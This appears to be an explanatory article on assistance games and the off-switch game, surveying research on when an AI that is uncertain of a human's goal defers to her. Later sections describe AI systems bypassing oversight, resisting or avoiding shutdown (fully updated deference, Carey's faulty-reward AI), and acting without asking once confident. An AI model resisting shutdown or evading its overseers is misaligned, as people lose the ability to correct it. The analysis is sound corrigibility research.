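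Even then, comparisons don't measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. If asking lowers everyone's payoff by 0.48, to 0.52, it is worse on average than answering A immediately, which gives 0.55. But the 30% whose second choice is A get only 0.5 from that answer, so they still slightly prefer to be asked, and the vote stays at 60 to 40 in favour of the question. When asking lowers the payoff by between 0.45 and 0.5, training on comparisons would produce an AI that asks when it should answer immediately.

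The method also relies on raters behaving as real users will. A rater who plays the user has to answer the AI's question from her own preferences, or from a role whose preferences match a real person's. The language model then learns to respond well to how raters answered. If a later user means something different by the same reply, the frozen scores won't correct the mistake, and the AI has to notice it from what the user says next.

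## What equilibria arise when the AI shares the human's goal but does not know it?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called the assistance game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, after an older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from what she does. By their definition, a game consists of

- a set S of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player
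- the probability T(s′ | s, h, a) that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the human takes action h and the AI takes action a
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, and a reward function R(s, h, a; θ)
- a prior over the opening state and θ
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Nature first draws the opening state and θ from the prior. Both players see the state, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward. The human's strategy can depend on θ and on everything that has happened so far. The AI's strategy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, because these would reveal information about θ.

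This is a Bayesian game with identical payoffs and one informed player. The human's type is θ, and the AI has only one possible type. Even if the reward function doesn't explicitly reward teaching or learning, the human has a reason to teach and the AI has a reason to learn, because a better-informed AI earns more for both. An earlier model by Fern and colleagues also had an AI help a person with a hidden goal, but it treated the person as part of the environment, so she could not choose to teach the AI.

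### Why the best pair of strategies is an equilibrium

The pair of strategies with the highest average payoff under the prior is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Neither player can gain by switching strategy, because both receive the same payoff and no other pair has a higher average. No single type of human can gain either, because the average is a weighted sum over types and one type's gain would raise it. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) proves this for any number of players with identical payoffs, and shows that no other equilibrium is better for some type without being worse for another.

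The players also never need to randomise. A randomised strategy has an expected payoff equal to the average of the deterministic strategies it mixes, so at least one of those is at least as good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that if an optimal pair involves randomising, several deterministic pairs must tie for best.

An equilibrium need not give the players the highest payoff available. In the game with two answer lengths, babbling was an equilibrium with a payoff of 0.6, although a payoff of 1 was possible. To do better, both players had to change their strategies at once.

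### Paperclips and staples

In the paperclip example, the human makes two items, and then the AI makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Her earlier cut-offs of 1/3 and 2/3 were assumptions, but in the game she chooses them herself.

Suppose the human ignores the AI and maximises the value of her own two items. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. She makes two staples when θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips when it is above. One of each is optimal only when θ is exactly 1/2, where all three options tie. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this demonstration by expert, and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human behaves this way.

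If the AI expects the human to act as an expert, it responds to two staples by making 90 staples. After seeing two staples, its posterior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1/2, with mean 1/4, so 90 staples have an expected value of 67.5, compared with 50 for making 50 of each item. It responds to two paperclips by making 90 paperclips. If the human makes one of each, the AI infers that θ is 1/2 and makes 50 of each.

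A human who anticipates these responses compares the totals:

- two staples: 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ)
- one of each: 1 + 50 = 51
- two paperclips: 2θ + 90θ = 92θ

One of each is now best when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446), where 92(1 − θ) = 51, and 51/92 (about 0.554), where 92θ = 51. At θ = 0.49, for example, an expert makes two staples, because they are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. The total is then 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the total rises to 51.

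The AI has no reason to change its responses when she does this. After she makes one of each, its posterior runs from 41/92 to 51/92 and still has mean 1/2. After she makes two staples, the mean falls from 0.25 to 0.22, which favours staples even more. So the two strategies are an equilibrium, and no other pair does better.

| Strategies | Average total reward | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human; AI always makes 50 of each | 51.50 | No |
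| Human switches at 1/3 and 2/3; AI follows her lead | 68.11 | No |
| Backwards code: two paperclips mean "make staples", and the reverse | 68.28 | Yes |
| Expert human; AI would answer one of each with 90 staples | 69.00 | Yes |
| Human switches at 41/92 and 51/92; AI follows her lead | 69.27 | Yes, the best |
| AI can see θ | 69.28 | (a different game) |

Teaching raises the average by only 0.27 here, but even an AI that could see θ would add only slightly more. The entire gain goes to the 11% of humans whose θ lies between the two cut-offs, and they get 2.5 more on average.

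Two of the worse pairs in the table are also equilibria. In the backwards code, a human who likes staples makes two paperclips, because the AI will then make 90 staples. She gets those staples but wastes her own two items. In the equilibrium worth 69.00, the AI would take one paperclip and one staple as a sign that she likes staples. No human then gains by making one of each, so none does, and the AI has no data to correct its belief using Bayes' rule.

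However, there is no equilibrium in which the AI ignores the human's choices. If it did, she would make whichever items she preferred, and the AI would do better by using those choices to learn her preferences. Babbling is always an equilibrium when messages don't directly affect payoffs, but here the items she makes as signals are themselves valuable.

In the best equilibrium, the human's feedback is meant to teach the AI, so an AI that treats it as expert behaviour misinterprets it. If the human makes one of each item, such an AI concludes that θ is exactly 1/2, when it could be anything from 0.446 to 0.554. The mistake is harmless in this game because the AI has only three options and still picks the right one.

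### One planner in place of two players

In larger games the best pair of strategies is hard to find, because each player's best strategy depends on the other's. For teams whose members all make private observations, the running time of general algorithms grows doubly exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that assistance games are easier to solve, because the human's only private information is θ, which she learns at the start and which never changes.

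Their proof replaces the two players with an imaginary coordinator that sees only what both players see. Because the coordinator doesn't know θ, it gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ, and it gives the AI an action. It then observes the human's action and updates its probabilities for θ by Bayes' rule. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent that can't see the full state of the world. Its state is the pair (s, θ), so a game with 100 states and 10 possible values of θ becomes a POMDP with 1,000 states.

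The coordinator has the same information as the AI, so they have the same belief about θ. Some optimal pair of strategies therefore depends only on the current state and that belief, plus θ in the human's case. For example, the AI does not need to remember why it thinks the human probably likes staples.

In the paperclip game, the coordinator has to choose a cut-off c. The human makes two staples below c, two paperclips above 1 − c, and one of each in between. If the AI follows her lead, the average total is

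V(c) = 184(c − c²/2) + 51(1 − 2c).

The slope of V is 184(1 − c) − 102, which is zero when 92(1 − c) = 51, the same equation the human solved for herself. Moving the cut-off slightly affects only the humans at the border, so the coordinator can't improve on a cut-off at which they are indifferent.

The coordinator's POMDP can still be very large, because the number of possible rules is exponential in the number of types. With three human actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. Once the AI's plan is fixed, each type of human can pick her best action separately, which means ten choices among three actions. The method also allows for humans who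 are not perfectly rational. In the larger games that it made solvable, the human taught the AI, which interpreted her actions as teaching.

The reduction also assumes that the human and the AI can agree on their strategies before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a person to follow the coordinator's rules, and they leave open how two independent players would arrive at compatible strategies.

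### Teaching, and reading it as teaching

In 2016 the same authors measured the benefit of teaching in a simulated navigation task. In the first half of each run, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid, and the robot learned from the demonstration. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and steered itself. The reward at each square depended on how close it was to 3 or 10 landmarks, with weights that only the human knew. The authors drew 500 sets of weights at random and compared two kinds of demonstration on each.

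An expert demonstration went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that square was. An instructive demonstration gave up some reward to show more of the map. It followed a path whose mix of landmarks resembled what a robot with the right weights would encounter, and in the paper's illustration it visited both high-reward areas. Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure, including the reward the robot lost by not knowing the true weights. Teaching helped even though the robot still assumed it was watching an expert.

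A follow-up varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, and the instructive demonstrations worked best when it expected an intermediate level of rationality. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from the demonstrations. One that expects perfection also has trouble, because many sets of weights have the same best path, so the human can't show it which set she has.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) changes the robot as well. The human chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward the team can expect after that action and β measures how reliably she picks the best one. Q takes into account what the robot will infer from the action, so she tends to choose actions that teach it the goal. The robot uses the same formula to interpret her actions, so Q and the robot's interpretation depend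 on each other. The paper looks for a pair that is consistent at each step, working backwards from the end of the task.

In one test in a simulated kitchen, the human wants soup but the robot believes that she wants salad. She does nothing for one turn. A robot that assumes she is an expert acting alone fails to work out the recipe. From the same actions, the pragmatic robot reasons that somebody who wanted salad would have added spinach, and it switches to soup.

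With four recipes, the team cooked the right one this often:

| Human's reliability | Expert human, literal robot | Teaching human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching mattered more than rationality here, since an imperfectly rational teacher (β = 5) got much better results than a perfectly rational expert who wasn't teaching. But the simulated human always behaved as the robot's model predicted, and real people may not.

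### A failure that neither side can fix alone

An example in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how badly a literal reading can go wrong. A human and a robot are building a shape out of four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. She places a block, and then the robot places the last one. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect block loses 1.

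Suppose the robot starts out 20% confident that she wants the wide shape, and takes her for an expert acting alone. An expert who wanted the wide shape would have to play at the side, while one who wanted the tall shape could equally well play at the side or on top. If she plays at the side, the probability of the wide shape rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The robot still thinks the tall shape more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she plays on top instead, the robot becomes certain she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. A human who wants the wide shape can't get it whatever she does. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability that she wants the wide shape is below 1/3, and assuming she is more rational doesn't help.

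This outcome is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Humans who want the wide shape get 0 from either move and those who want the tall one get 2 from either, so neither type has a reason to change. The robot's inference is also correct, given how they behave. The average payoff is 1.6, but another pair of strategies would give everybody 2. To reach it, humans who want the tall shape have to stop playing at the side, though this doesn't raise their own payoff, and the robot has to treat a block at the side as proof that the human wants the wide shape.

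Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reach the better equilibrium with one extra round of reasoning. They imagine a human who faces a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes, but makes serious ones less often. If she wants the tall shape, she should now play on top, because that makes the robot certain, and so less likely to make a mistake. At the noise level used in most of their plots, playing on top is worth 1.76 to her and playing at the side 1.32. If she wants the wide shape, the side is worth 0.68 and the top −0.24. The actual robot assumes that she reasons this way, so it learns what she wants from her first block, whatever it believed before. If she does reason this way, she always gets the right shape.

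Only the imagined mistakes break the tie. If the robot's initial probability is below 1/3, the difference between the human's options shrinks exponentially as those mistakes become rarer, and only an extremely careful human would act on it.

The theorem covers games in which every goal has its own best teaching actions, shared with no other goal, and in which taking them doesn't lower the payoff. One round of this reasoning then produces the best equilibrium of the whole game, because the robot knows the goal after the human's first action. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side. The paperclip game doesn't qualify, because the human has only three actions to cover infinitely many values of θ, and at θ = 0.49 teaching lowers her payoff by 0.02. The paper leaves games in which one action has to stand for several goals to future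 work. It calls the robot corrigible because the human can steer it to either shape from any starting belief, which is a narrower property than letting her overrule it or switch it off.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

People rarely agree on a code with an AI in advance, but the two might develop one by trial and error. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with many rounds, where the human may have a different need in each round. She sees the need and acts, the AI sees her action and responds, and then both see the reward. The paper compares their total reward with what the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned.

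Their algorithms achieve at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the benchmark, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. The average shortfall per round halves each time T becomes 16 times larger, so it becomes negligible in the long run. If the human and the AI start with a shared codebook that lets her announce a change of plan and spell out what the AI should do from then on, the total shortfall grows roughly as √T, and the average halves each time T quadruples.

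The 63% comes from the difficulty of choosing a good set of answers. Suppose a user has one of six equally likely needs and can press one of two buttons, which only send a signal. The AI assigns one of three answers to each button, and the user presses whichever button gives her an answer she can use. Answer X meets needs 2 to 5, Y meets needs 1 to 3, and Z meets needs 4 to 6. Assigning Y and Z meets all six needs. But a planner that chose one answer at a time would start with X, which meets the most needs, and adding Y or Z would then meet only one more, for a total of five.

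With many buttons and answers, this is the maximum coverage problem. Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turned coverage problems into assistance games and showed that no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee more than this share of the joint reward unless RP = NP. RP = NP would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP, which computer scientists generally doubt.

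This limit applies to the worst case, and in the proof's hard cases the human has only a few signals. If she can name each need in words without reducing the payoff, the AI only has to find the best answer to each. The result therefore matters more for ratings and button presses than for conversation.

The algorithms also require a lot of both players. The human has to plan for both of them and change the plan rarely, which no ordinary user would do. The AI has to run a separate trial-and-error learner for each of the human's actions and adapt whenever the human's plan changes. It also has to see the reward after every round, but it doesn't see it in the standard assistance game, and a chatbot seldom finds out how useful its answer was. Finally, the guarantee requires that the human's needs don't depend on past play. With two signals and three needs, an adversary who chose each need based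 on past play could make any pair of learners score at least 1/6 of a point per round below the benchmark.

### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* uses the video game Minecraft, where a human builds a house out of blocks and an AI helps without seeing the plan. The building area is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect change.

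PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this task. Early in training most of the AI's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best of many variants built 7% of the house. Rewarding the AI only for its own blocks helped a little, but the paper warns that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the AI might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could do the work itself.

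AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, uses those predictions to plan. The network's prediction of the finished house is, in effect, the AI's belief about θ. The resulting AI built 27% of the house, and the simulated human needed 158 block actions instead of 200.

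The training finds the AI's best response to a fixed model of the human, whereas an equilibrium also requires the human to best-respond to the AI. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of model. Models that assumed nearly rational humans predicted real players badly and produced the worst assistants. The best models combined planning with imitation of real players, using 18 recorded sessions from five people. Half of those sessions included a human helper, so any teaching the model does comes from what people did in them.

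Sixteen participants then built a house alone and with each of three helpers, in random order and without being told who or what was helping. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an AI trained to imitate such a helper. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were especially impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero removed others that were wrong for the same reason, so it was using the correction as information about the plan.

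The Minecraft experiments compared the method with imitation, the first stage of chatbot training, but not with full RLHF, which the researchers found hard to apply to single moves in the game. The paper also sketches an assistance game for language models. One model would play a user with a task that the assistant can't see, and the two would exchange messages. Another model would then judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions, and it would gain little by convincing the user that an unfinished task was done.

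## When is it an equilibrium for the AI to let the human decide?

In the block-building game, the robot placed the last block, so the human could not stop it if it had misunderstood her. An AI could instead announce its plan and let her block it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an AI that shares her goal would choose to do this. The paper responds to an old worry that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off.

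### The off-switch game

The AI moves first and has three options:

- It can act without asking, which gives both players a payoff of U, the action's value to the human.
- It can do nothing, which gives both players 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows the action, and both players get U, or switches the AI off, and both get 0.

Acting without asking represents any way of bypassing human oversight, including disabling the off switch. Nature draws U from a prior, and only the human sees it, so U is her type.

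Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action of value U. Deferring to her is then worth E[π(U)U] on average, and the AI's incentive to defer is the amount by which this exceeds the better of its other two options:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and blocks it otherwise, so deferring to her yields the larger of U and 0. This is at least as good as either acting or doing nothing for every possible U, and therefore also on average, so Δ is never negative. Δ is strictly positive whenever the AI thinks the action might help and might harm, because deferring then avoids the harm of always acting and gains the benefit lost by never acting.

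Suppose an AI could reorganise a user's calendar. The new calendar is worth 10 to her if she likes it and −20 if she doesn't, and the AI thinks there is a 0.6 probability that she will like it. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so an AI that couldn't ask would do nothing. Asking a rational user is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she accepts the change if she would like it and otherwise rejects it, for a payoff of 0. If the probability is 0.95, acting is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 9.5. Even an AI that is nearly sure should ask, because asking doesn't lower the payoff and removes the risk of making a change she dislikes.

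In both cases the AI defers in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and the human allows exactly the changes she likes. At 0.95 there is also a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in which the AI never asks. If the human plans to refuse every proposal, asking is worth 0, so the AI does better by acting without asking. Since the AI never asks, her plan doesn't affect her payoff, and neither player gains by switching alone. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules this out, because the human would allow a change she liked if she were asked about it.

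The AI has an incentive to defer because the human's decision depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, deferring would be worth only a fraction of E[U], which is never more than the AI could expect from the better of acting and doing nothing.

### Deferring to someone who makes mistakes

If the user makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, asking her is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 in the first case, which is still better than doing nothing. In the second case, asking is worth 7.4, which is less than acting without asking, so the AI reorganises the calendar without consulting her.

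| Probability that she likes the change | Act | Do nothing | Ask a rational user | Ask a user who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

With these payoffs, the AI asks the error-prone user whenever the probability lies between 1/3 and 8/9. An AI that already knows what the action is worth has nothing to learn from her, so asking is the worse option if there is any chance she will make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

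People presumably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The same paper therefore also considers a human who allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/τ)), where a larger τ means more mistakes. With τ = 5 she makes the wrong choice 27% of the time when U is 5 or −5, but only 2% of the time when it is 20 or −20. Suppose that the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved that the AI defers exactly when

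|μ| ≤ σ²/(2τ).

With τ = 5 and σ = 10, the AI defers as long as its estimate of U is between −10 and 10. If σ falls to 5, the range shrinks to between −2.5 and 2.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the AI more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful. In their simulations, the human's payoff was highest when the AI was exactly as uncertain as a correct application of Bayes' rule would make it. The loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions the AI could choose from.

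### Mistakes as part of the human's type

In equilibrium, every type of every player does as well as it can, but a human who presses the wrong button does not. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) solves this problem by having Nature draw, after U, whether the human is rational or "anti-rational". An anti-rational human wants the opposite of what is good for her and pursues it without error. A person who errs 20% of the time is modeled as rational with probability 0.8 and anti-rational with probability 0.2. Both types play their best responses, so this is an ordinary Bayesian game.

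Acting beats deferring in this game when

P(U≥0) · P(anti-rational | U≥0) · E[U | U≥0] + P(U<0) · P(rational | U<0) · E[U | U<0] > 0.

The first term is what the AI gains by taking good actions that the human would wrongly block. The second, which is negative, is the harm from taking bad actions that she would rightly block. In the calendar example with probability 0.95, the sum is 1.9 − 0.8 = 1.1, which is the difference between 8.5 and 7.4.

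This condition differs from the one that Wängberg and colleagues printed. Theirs has the same second term, but a slip in the algebra turns the first into −P(U≥0) · P(rational | U≥0) · E[U | U≥0]. Neither term can then be positive, so under the printed condition the AI would never strictly prefer to bypass the human, not even one who always chose wrongly. (Their main theorem has a separate misprint. In the value of deferring, it gives the probability of a rational human where its proof has that of an anti-rational one.)

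If the human errs equally often in both directions, at a rate ε, the corrected condition simplifies. Let B be the expected benefit, P(U≥0) · E[U | U≥0], and H the expected harm, P(U<0) · E[−U | U<0]. Asking beats acting when ε/(1 − ε) is less than H/B, and it beats doing nothing when ε/(1 − ε) is less than B/H. With P(U≥0) = 0.95, B is 9.5 and H is 1, so the AI stops asking once the human errs more than about 9.5% of the time.

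The AI's choice also depends on which kind of mistake the user makes. Suppose the AI is 95% confident that a change is good, and the user wrongly refuses 20% of good changes but never allows a bad one. Asking her is then worth 7.6, and the AI acts without asking. If she instead allows 20% of bad changes but never refuses a good one, asking is worth 9.3, and the AI asks. A confident AI therefore bypasses a cautious supervisor more readily than a careless one, even though the cautious supervisor protects better if the AI's confidence is misplaced.

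### Learning preferences before deciding whether to ask

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that people who make mistakes are not trying to minimise their own utility. They add that the AI in Wängberg and colleagues' model never learns about the human's preferences. In their version, the human first sends the AI comparisons, such as between risottos made with different amounts of butter. The AI uses these to estimate how much she would like any recipe. It then considers a new recipe, and can cook it, stay with the usual one, or let her choose. Her choices contain random noise, so she tends to confuse recipes that she likes almost equally.

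The results match those of the original game. If the human is rational and the AI is uncertain, deferring is always optimal. If the human makes mistakes and the AI has no uncertainty, deferring is never optimal. If the human makes mistakes and the AI is uncertain, whether deferring is optimal depends on the parameter values. In a simulation of 1,000 humans, each of whom sent 30 noisy comparisons, an AI that kept only the single best-fitting utility function never deferred. Three methods that kept track of uncertainty sometimes deferred, and even the crudest of them made nearly the same decisions as the most accurate.

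A standard reward model is also a single best fit, so an AI that maximised the model's score would have no reason to consult a fallible user. Keeping track of uncertainty only partly solves this, because the decision to ask also depends on how large the possible gains and losses are. Error-free comparisons don't show these sizes, so the AI has to take them partly from its prior.

#### Can the human gain by lying?

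According to Benavoli and colleagues, the human has no reason to lie, since the AI is trying to maximise her payoff. This is correct for a rational human, because the AI lets her choose regardless of what she has said before, so she gets the better option. Benavoli and colleagues allow an exception when noise distorts her judgement, and they leave repeated interactions to future work.

A human who makes mistakes can have another reason to lie. Suppose the calendar assistant starts with a probability of 0.8 that the user will like its new plan, and that she errs 20% of the time when it asks for permission. The assistant first asks whether she liked an earlier change. Of the users who would like the new plan, 90% liked the earlier change, as did 40% of the others. If she says yes, the probability rises to 0.9, which is above the limit of 8/9, so the assistant goes ahead without asking for permission.

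A user who liked the earlier change but knows she would dislike the new plan then gets −20. If she had said she disliked the earlier change, the probability would have fallen to 0.4, the AI would have asked for permission, and she would have lost only 4 on average. Although she and the AI have the same goal, an AI that takes her answer literally gives her a reason to answer falsely.

#### Questions that cost something

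As in the earlier three-answer example, an uncertain AI should ask only if it expects the answer to raise utility by more than asking lowers it. Benavoli and colleagues show that when messages lower utility, an AI without uncertainty never asks, even if the human is rational. They conclude that a human who wants to keep the off switch should not count her messages to the AI as a loss of utility.

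#### Options the human cannot compare

Sometimes neither option is better, for instance when one recipe is tastier and the other healthier. In the signalling game, the human can say she can't choose, and the payoff from deferring becomes a set of two values instead of one number. Whether the AI defers depends on how it compares a set with a number. Under a cautious rule, it defers only if the lower value is at least as good as the alternatives. Under a more generous rule, only the higher value has to be.

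Annotators usually have to pick one of two answers even when they can't compare them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the AI, because she may choose differently the next time.

The effect can be large enough to end deference. Suppose a user can't compare 40% of the pairs she sees and tosses a coin for those. If she sees every pair twice, she reverses herself on 20% of them, as often as someone who picks the wrong answer 11% of the time. An AI that attributed the reversals to mistakes would put her error rate above the 9.5% limit in the calendar example and stop asking her, although she had never made a mistake. Letting annotators answer "I can't compare these" would remove the confusion.

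### When the AI knows something too

So far the human has known everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops this assumption. In its main example a user wants to delete some files, and her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0. The AI has a piece of code that is equally likely to be written for the old version or the new one. She knows only the version and the AI knows only the type of code. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

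| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff is then 1. The players do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, and the average payoff rises to 1.75. This is the best pair of strategies, so it sometimes benefits the user for the AI to act without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational.

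If the AI could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would be 2. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* proves more generally that the AI loses nothing by always deferring if its observations add nothing to what the human knows. But giving the human some but not all of what the AI observes, or letting the two exchange a limited number of messages, sometimes makes the AI defer less in the best pair of strategies.

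Adding a second AI can also stop an AI from deferring. In an example by Agrawal and colleagues, two AIs each control an advertising campaign under one manager, who makes mistakes with τ = 1. Each AI expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The limit for deferring is 0.5, so if the other campaign were not running, each AI would ask the manager before launching. But the campaigns share a budget if both run, and in the only equilibrium without randomising, both AIs launch without asking. An AI that waits gives the manager the chance to run only the other campaign, which the waiting AI expects to lose money.

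The example requires the two AIs to disagree openly about the campaigns, which they could not do if they had a common prior. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that deference still holds when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values.

### What happens as the AI becomes more confident?

The AI has less reason to defer as it learns, because it defers only when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2τ) and learning reduces σ². Suppose the AI estimates U at 5 and the human has τ = 5, so it defers as long as σ² is at least 50. If σ² starts at 400 and each observation of the human's preferences has a noise variance of 400, n observations reduce σ² to 400/(n + 1). If the estimate stays at 5, the AI stops deferring after the eighth observation.

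In the model, it is good for the human that the AI stops asking, because it does so only when a question would lower her expected payoff. But this is dangerous if the AI has misunderstood what she wants and becomes more confident anyway. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but doesn't know what that colour is. The AI would do better to find out the colour and then make the paperclips than to be switched off. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now, because it can't learn anything once it is off. People therefore can't count on it to let them switch it off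 just because a world they shaped themselves would contain plenty of the right colour.

In the original game, the human's decision is the AI's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other sources might disable the off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the calendar example with probability 0.6, suppose the AI could disable the switch, study the user's past behaviour and reach the right conclusion 90% of the time. This would be worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6, compared with 3.2 for asking a user who errs 20% of the time. The AI would still ask a rational user, which is worth 6. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that the game also lasts only one round, so an AI that is switched off loses no later opportunities to act.

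Stuart Russell, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game", replied to the essay that an AI which starts from a weak prior and gradually learns would still let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the paper. He also rejected the complaint that learning human values only moves the problem to the choice of a learning rule. He compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down an algorithm is real progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a learning rule is probably much simpler than a full description of human values, but denied that it helps with the off switch. He argued that an AI with a perfect rule doesn't need a switch, and an AI whose rule leads to the wrong values won't let anyone use one.

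Yudkowsky's conclusion is too strong for an AI that is still learning, which may let people correct it if it expects their corrections to be useful. But he is right about the long run. An AI that interprets the evidence correctly gets closer to people's values as it learns, provided its prior gives some probability to what they really want. If the prior gives that zero probability, no amount of evidence can raise it, and the AI becomes confident of something false.

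*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can make a confident AI act without asking. An assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It believes that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so it is 90% sure that she would want it. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer is always right. If more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, because of a noisy connection or because she doesn't admit what she wants, the AI does better to book without asking.

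Neth adds that deferring is different from learning. An AI that could hear Alice's answer and then choose its own action would never lose by listening. But if 2% of answers were misleading, it would book the hotel even if she said no. Whether the AI obeys her therefore depends on its prior, and Neth doubts that a correct prior is any easier to write down than a correct reward function. The reason for making the AI uncertain was to avoid needing a correct reward function.

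### Faults the AI cannot detect

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which a programming error removes the AI's incentive to defer. The human's reward depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One path gives her 2 − 52θ and another gives her 1. With 10% probability, the AI's reward function has a sign error, so it calculates the first path's reward as 2 + 52θ. This is more than 1 for either value of θ, so the faulty AI takes the first path whatever she tells it. When θ is 1, she loses 50. This happens 5% of the time and lowers her expected reward by 2.5. The other outcomes can't make up for that loss because none is worth more than 2.

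Adding a shutdown command doesn't help. The AI is uncertain about θ but not about the sign, so nothing it could learn about θ from the command would make shutting down look better. If the programmers force the AI to obey the command, the human can get 0.9 on average. She asks for the safe path and orders a shutdown if the AI takes the other one, which gives her 1 when the AI works properly and 0 when it doesn't.

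However, a faulty AI will avoid the point where the shutdown command works if it can. Carey tried two rewards to prevent this. A large reward for shutting down also makes a working AI shut down, so the human gets nothing. If the reward instead equals what the AI expects from carrying on, the AI won't avoid the switch when doing so leaves it worse off, but it will when doing so brings even a tiny benefit.

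The off-switch theorem still holds, but it assumes that the AI's prior and reward function have no such errors, and people want an off switch for when they do. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is wrong, along with some incentive for the AI to keep the module.

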